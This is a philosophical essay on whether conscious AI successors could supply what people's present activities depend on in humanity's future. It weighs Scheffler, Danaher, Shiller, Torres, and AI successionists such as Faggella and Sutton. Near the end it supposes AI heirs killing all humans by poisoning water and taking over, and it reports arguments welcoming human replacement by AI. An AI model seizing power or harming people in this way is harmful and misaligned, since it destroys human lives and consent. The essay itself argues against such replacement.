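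Some activities would still depend on humanity's future even if AI heirs had minds as rich as ours. To benefit from an activity, a being needs the particular interest that the activity serves, not just interests of some kind. A conscious AI heir still would not be a cancer patient, a patriot's descendant or a childless couple's baby. In these cases people want something for human beings that only human beings can receive.

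AI heirs could therefore supply most of what depends on the future only if two further conditions hold. The heirs would have to be able to appreciate and value things, and people's hopes for the future would have to be mostly about books, theorems and practices rather than the health and happiness of future humans. A solitary number theorist might get nearly everything she wanted from AI heirs, but a couple whose hopes are all for their grandchildren would get almost nothing. We can't tell from the table whether the second condition holds, because its nine activities are examples and not a survey of what people care about.

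A last generation that could not tell whether its AI heirs would have minds could still choose its projects sensibly. It could set up nature reserves for the heirs to run, since the animals would benefit either way. It could spend its medical budget on treatments that would be ready while there were still patients. It might also go on writing novels, but would be wise to write them mainly for living readers.

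## If little depends on the future, how much would AI heirs add?

The claim that AI heirs could supply most of what depends on humanity's future is about a proportion, so people can accept it while disagreeing about how much depends on that future. If little does, AI heirs would add little, just as a travel insurer that covers 80 percent of losses pays little to a customer who has lost only a toothbrush.

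A small calculation, which is this reference's own, separates the two claims. Count everything a person values as 1. Let *d* be the dependent share, the part that needs a future at all, and let *s* be the supplied share, the part of *d* that AI heirs could provide. If humanity ends and AI heirs follow, then:

- she keeps 1 − *d* whether or not the heirs exist
- the heirs add *d* × *s*
- she still loses *d* × (1 − *s*)

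The figures in the table are invented, since nobody has measured either share.

| Person | *d* | *s* | Heirs add | Still lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A historian who loves her archives and her students, and also hopes for later readers | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| A cancer researcher who works mainly for future patients | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A retired man who lives for dinners with friends, and would like someone to solve an old chess problem | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |

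AI heirs would add nearly as much for the cancer researcher as for the historian, but even with them, the researcher would lose ten times as much as the historian. The heirs would add least for the retired man because he wanted so little from the future, though they would supply all of it.

The heirs cannot add more than *d*, however good they are at carrying things on. If someone agrees with Frankfurt, Wolf and Johnston and puts *d* at 0.1, the heirs would add between 0 and 0.1, so whether AI systems can be conscious hardly matters for her present activities. It matters much more for someone who agrees with Scheffler and puts *d* at 0.8.

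The two shares can also vary together across a population, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong result. The researcher and the retired man have an average *d* of 0.45 and an average *s* of 0.625. Multiplying these gives 0.28, but the heirs would add an average of only 0.15, because *s* is higher for the retired man, whose *d* is lower. A survey would therefore have to ask the same people both how much they needed a future and how much AI heirs could provide.

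### When values do not add up

These sums treat the things a person values as separate items, which can be wrong even for a single project. An opera, for example, needs both singers and listeners. If AI heirs could sing it beautifully but could not hear it as music, adding up the parts might give them credit for half of what the composer wanted, while she would probably say they had given her nothing.

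Losing one source of value can also reduce what a person gets from others. Suppose a woman gets 0.3 of what she values from planning parks for later generations, and 0.7 from her garden and her friends. If humanity's end makes the planning pointless, and her sadness about this takes away a quarter of what she gets from everything else, she loses 0.3 + (0.25 × 0.7), or 0.475, although only 0.3 came from something that needed a future. If AI heirs gave her planning a point again, she might also enjoy her garden as she used to, and they would then have added more than 0.3.

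If the whole of a good life depended on its place in a chain of generations, as Scheffler's holistic reply suggests, the list would be useless. Her *d* would be close to 1, and *s* would depend on whether AI heirs counted as further links in the chain, so they would restore either almost everything or almost nothing.

A better definition compares the value of a person's activities, taken together, in three cases: with a human future, with no future, and with AI heirs only. Then *d* is the proportion of the value with a human future that she loses if there is no future, and *s* is the fraction of that loss that the heirs restore. This allows for activities that affect each other's value, but it means that nobody can find *d* by going through her activities one at a time.

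On this definition, *s* can be below 0 or above 1. It would be above 1 if AI heirs were better successors than human beings, as Danaher thinks they might be. It would be negative if they were worse than no successors at all. For example, a poet might prefer having no heirs to having heirs who kept her poems only to ridicule them.

### A reason that shrinks with the dependent share

Danaher's reason for creating artificial offspring comes from Scheffler's claim that a collective afterlife helps give meaning to people's present lives. Danaher says in a footnote that meaning comes in degrees, and that a life has more of it when it satisfies more of the relevant conditions. A small *d* would therefore weaken his reason but not eliminate it.

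In the earlier example, AI heirs raised the chance that anyone would be there in a thousand years from 90 to 95 percent. They would be the only successors in just that extra 5 percent of cases, so a person living now could expect them to add 0.05 × *d* × *s*. If *s* is 1, this comes to 0.04 when *d* is 0.8 and to 0.005 when *d* is 0.1. A smaller *d* would not make the project less expensive or a mistake less dangerous. The project might therefore be worth the risk for people who depended heavily on the future but not for people who did not.

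Danaher could reply that artificial offspring would also be better than human successors, so people would gain something even if humanity survived. But *d* limits this gain too. If AI heirs were a fifth better than human successors (an *s* of 1.2), they would add only 0.02 for someone whose *d* was 0.1.

His other arguments do not make up the difference. He hopes that artificial offspring will carry on science, art and moral improvement, but he also says that people can pursue these within their own lives, and to that extent they do not need successors. He borrows another argument from the philosopher Dan Weijers, who thinks technology offers hope that present actions will have everlasting effects. Someone who found life less meaningful without everlasting effects would have a large *d*, so this argument also relies on dependence, and it requires even more from the future than Scheffler's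 does.

Danaher's remarks about pregnancy and inherited disease do not assume that human activity depends on humanity's future. But he presents them as comparisons between artificial and biological successors, so they may help people who want successors choose between the two. They give people who have little need of successors no reason to create any.

Danaher also says that people can benefit from artificial offspring without living to see them, as long as humanity is committed to creating them and will probably succeed. This answers the objection that the technology is a long way off. But the commitment would add little for the retired man in the table, who could enjoy his dinners without it.

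A philosopher who answers Scheffler by pointing to music, food and friendship therefore also weakens Danaher's case for artificial offspring. Defending artificial offspring would then require a different argument, based on something other than the meaning of present lives, such as how good the offspring's lives would be for them.

### Why extinction would still matter

Someone whose *d* was zero could know the asteroid was coming without thinking that her work had lost its point, but she would still have reason to care that it would kill her grandchildren. The dependence thesis is about what matters to people now and the value of what they are doing, so a small *d* has no bearing on the other reasons to care whether humanity survives.

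Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts these reasons by whether they concern the process of going extinct or the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them early against their will. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. On further-loss views, the absence of human beings is also bad, even if they disappear painlessly.

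Philosophers have proposed several such further losses. Some count the happy lives that nobody would live, which by one estimate could include those of at least 10^58 digital people. Others think the universe might lose the only creatures who can tell right from wrong. A third group points to unfinished projects, such as the search for a complete scientific theory of the universe. The dependence thesis is closest to this third concern, so showing that *d* is small might weaken that concern but would not affect the other two.

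These disagreements matter most when nobody dies early. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres, who holds an equivalence view, sees nothing bad in extinction if people freely choose not to have children. Someone who combined that view with a very small *d* could be calm about a voluntary end to humanity, but would have more reason to be troubled by the infertility scenario, where millions of people want children and cannot have them.

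Cholbi argues that even people who reject Scheffler's whole account of valuing can have equally strong moral reasons to want humanity to continue. His example of a person without a personalised relation to the future comes from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Strawson contrasts people who see their lives as stories with those he calls Episodics, who have little sense that their present self existed in the distant past or will exist in the distant future. An Episodic knows that she will turn seventy, but she does not feel that what happens to the seventy-year-old will be part of a continuing story.

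According to Cholbi, people who see their lives as stories may want later generations to carry on their values because death would otherwise leave the story incomplete. He finds this hope "strangely egoistic". An Episodic, who doesn't see her life as a story, can still hope that humanity lasts, because a longer human history would contain more good. Scheffler thinks time gives shape to a life and links it to other lives, whereas for Cholbi's Episodic it is more like a large empty field, with each additional year adding room for good things to happen.

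Cholbi admits that her reason depends on how life would go, since a longer history might be worse if future people would mostly be miserable. He also doesn't show that her reason is as strong as Scheffler's, because he gives no way of comparing a wish for a better world with a wish that one's own values will survive. But he does show that a person can want humanity to continue without needing it for her own sake.

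He presents this as help for Scheffler, since it would give the afterlife conjecture a wider base. But it supports the hope that humanity will survive more than it supports the conjecture. An Episodic potter could be very sorry that humanity was ending and go on making pots exactly as before. Her *d* for pottery would be zero, and her reason for wanting humanity to last would be as good as ever. (Cholbi does not take sides between her outlook and Scheffler's.)

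But if what matters is that good things happen in the field, the Episodic has to ask whether those in it must be human.

### People who welcome AI successors

Some philosophers and technologists think humanity's heirs need not be human. Shiller argues in the *Bioethics* paper "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" that humanity should eventually engineer its own extinction to make room for artificial beings with better lives. He assumes that engineers will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant feature they like, including consciousness, and to leave out human failings such as cruelty and decline with age.

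Shiller starts from a duty that most people accept, the duty not to make ourselves richer by overheating the planet. Doing so would be wrong even though the people who suffered would never have been born if we had acted differently. He sees no good way to accept a duty not to make the future much worse while denying a duty to make it much better when that takes only a small sacrifice from us. Land and energy are limited, and artificial beings could use them to live much better lives than ours. So he concludes that people should have artificial children instead of human ones, once this becomes possible.

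The dependence thesis enters this case for replacement only as a possible objection. Shiller's principle applies when the sacrifice is comparatively small, and a last generation that lost 0.6 of what it valued would be making a large one. Shiller replies that the last people need not despair, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny. But the people in Scheffler's infertile world also have each other, for several decades, and Scheffler still expects them to lose heart. Shiller's reply therefore succeeds only if *d* is small or *s* is large. A large *s* would remove an objection to his proposal, but it wouldn't be a reason to adopt it.

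Sigal Samuel's 2026 report for Vox describes an invitation-only symposium in New York the previous September, with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the audience. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and create forms of bliss and value that people cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it? Samuel also quotes Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, which wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Verdon has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

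Neither argument relies on the dependence thesis. Faggella could accept that every meal, friendship and symphony would be just as valuable if humanity were about to end, and his case for AI successors would be no weaker. The astrophysicist Martin Rees takes a similar position in Faggella's interview series, The Trajectory. According to the summary of *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be missing the chance to start a far more diverse and capable future, not the loss of our species.

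An AI company researcher whom Samuel met at the symposium came closer to Scheffler's concerns. He said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems were trained on human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. In effect, he claimed that *s* is high. But his remark is only a consolation, which wouldn't work for someone who wanted grandchildren and which someone who cared nothing for the human spirit wouldn't need.

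Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that human beings are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who ranks species from the standpoint of the cosmos. It is less effective against Shiller, because the artificial beings Shiller describes would also have lives that were valuable to them.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no one can decide for humanity as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

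Even if all four are true, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming it. He sees designed intelligence as one of four great stages in the history of the universe, after dust, stars and life. In the abstract for his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he recommends meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He does not say that present activities would be pointless without it.

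Sutton also told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers. If that were true, people could raise *s* for themselves by changing their attitude, at least where they want a sense of kinship from the future. Patel replied that kinship would not be enough, because the Nazis were human and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a new generation of them.

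*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views appeal to people who build AI because believing them eases the conflict between their work and its dangers. In these views, the builders are heroes and the future will be good. This explanation may be right, but people can believe something for comfort and still be correct. It is a better reason not to treat the applause at Faggella's symposium as evidence of how most people would feel about AI heirs than it is to reject the views themselves.

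### From AI heirs to replacement

AI heirs could be perfect successors for everyone's purposes, so that *s* is 1, in either of two histories. In one, a natural disease makes humanity infertile, the last people die in old age, and the heirs take over. In the other, the heirs kill everyone a century earlier by poisoning the water supply, and then take over. The heirs finish the same proofs and read the same novels in both histories. A high *s* is therefore compatible with mass murder and cannot by itself justify anything that people do to bring the heirs to power.

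Deaths would also destroy things whose value never depended on humanity's future. The retired man's dinners would keep their value if humanity were about to end, but he has to be alive to eat them. Someone killed at forty loses everything she would have enjoyed after that, and even perfect heirs could not give it back to her.

Replacement can be wrong even when nobody dies early. *Why I am not a successionist*, a forum post, describes chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The post contrasts this with the evolution of humans from apes. The llamas may well run the planet better, but the chimpanzees never agreed to be replaced. A woman who wanted children would have the same complaint against a government that sterilised her to make room for artificial children, even if those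 children would love her books.

Shiller accepts much of this. He rules out force and suicide, does not want to bar anyone from having children, and claims only that replacement would be the decent thing to do, which may fall short of an obligation. Even so, a gentle extinction might not have everyone's consent. Torres points out that humanity would eventually disappear if birth rates stayed too low, and that a population needs a minimum size to survive. Estimates of that minimum range from 150 to 40,000 people. A few families who wanted the human line to continue could have as many children as they liked and still see it die out because everyone else had stopped having children.

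We can easily lose sight of individuals when we talk about "humanity". Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that some writers treat humanity as something over and above particular people, which would remain the same even if different people replaced all of them. Someone who thinks this way might say that humanity lives on in its AI heirs when every human being is dead. Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, distinguishes "malignant" extinction from a "benign" kind, in which the species ends but its members survive by becoming posthuman. If that were possible, and people chose it freely, the objection about deaths would not apply. But extinction is not benign in this sense if AI heirs merely carry on people's projects, because the people themselves do not survive.

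Handing decisions to AI is a separate issue. A writer for Forethought argues that people should aim for some kind of handoff, in which the right AIs make important moral decisions. A handoff may be dangerous, but it need not remove the patients, readers and parents whom present activities are for.

The forum post's writer would accept AI successors if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but would not choose them over human descendants. Danaher does not want to rule out the biological path either. The calculation supports treating the two situations differently. If humanity would otherwise have no future, AI heirs add *d* × *s* to the value of present activities, so even imperfect heirs are worth having. If humanity would otherwise survive, the change is *d* × (*s* − 1), which is a loss whenever *s* is below 1. The historian would gain 0.24 from AI heirs if humanity were doomed, but lose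 0.06 if they replaced a humanity that could have survived, not counting any deaths.
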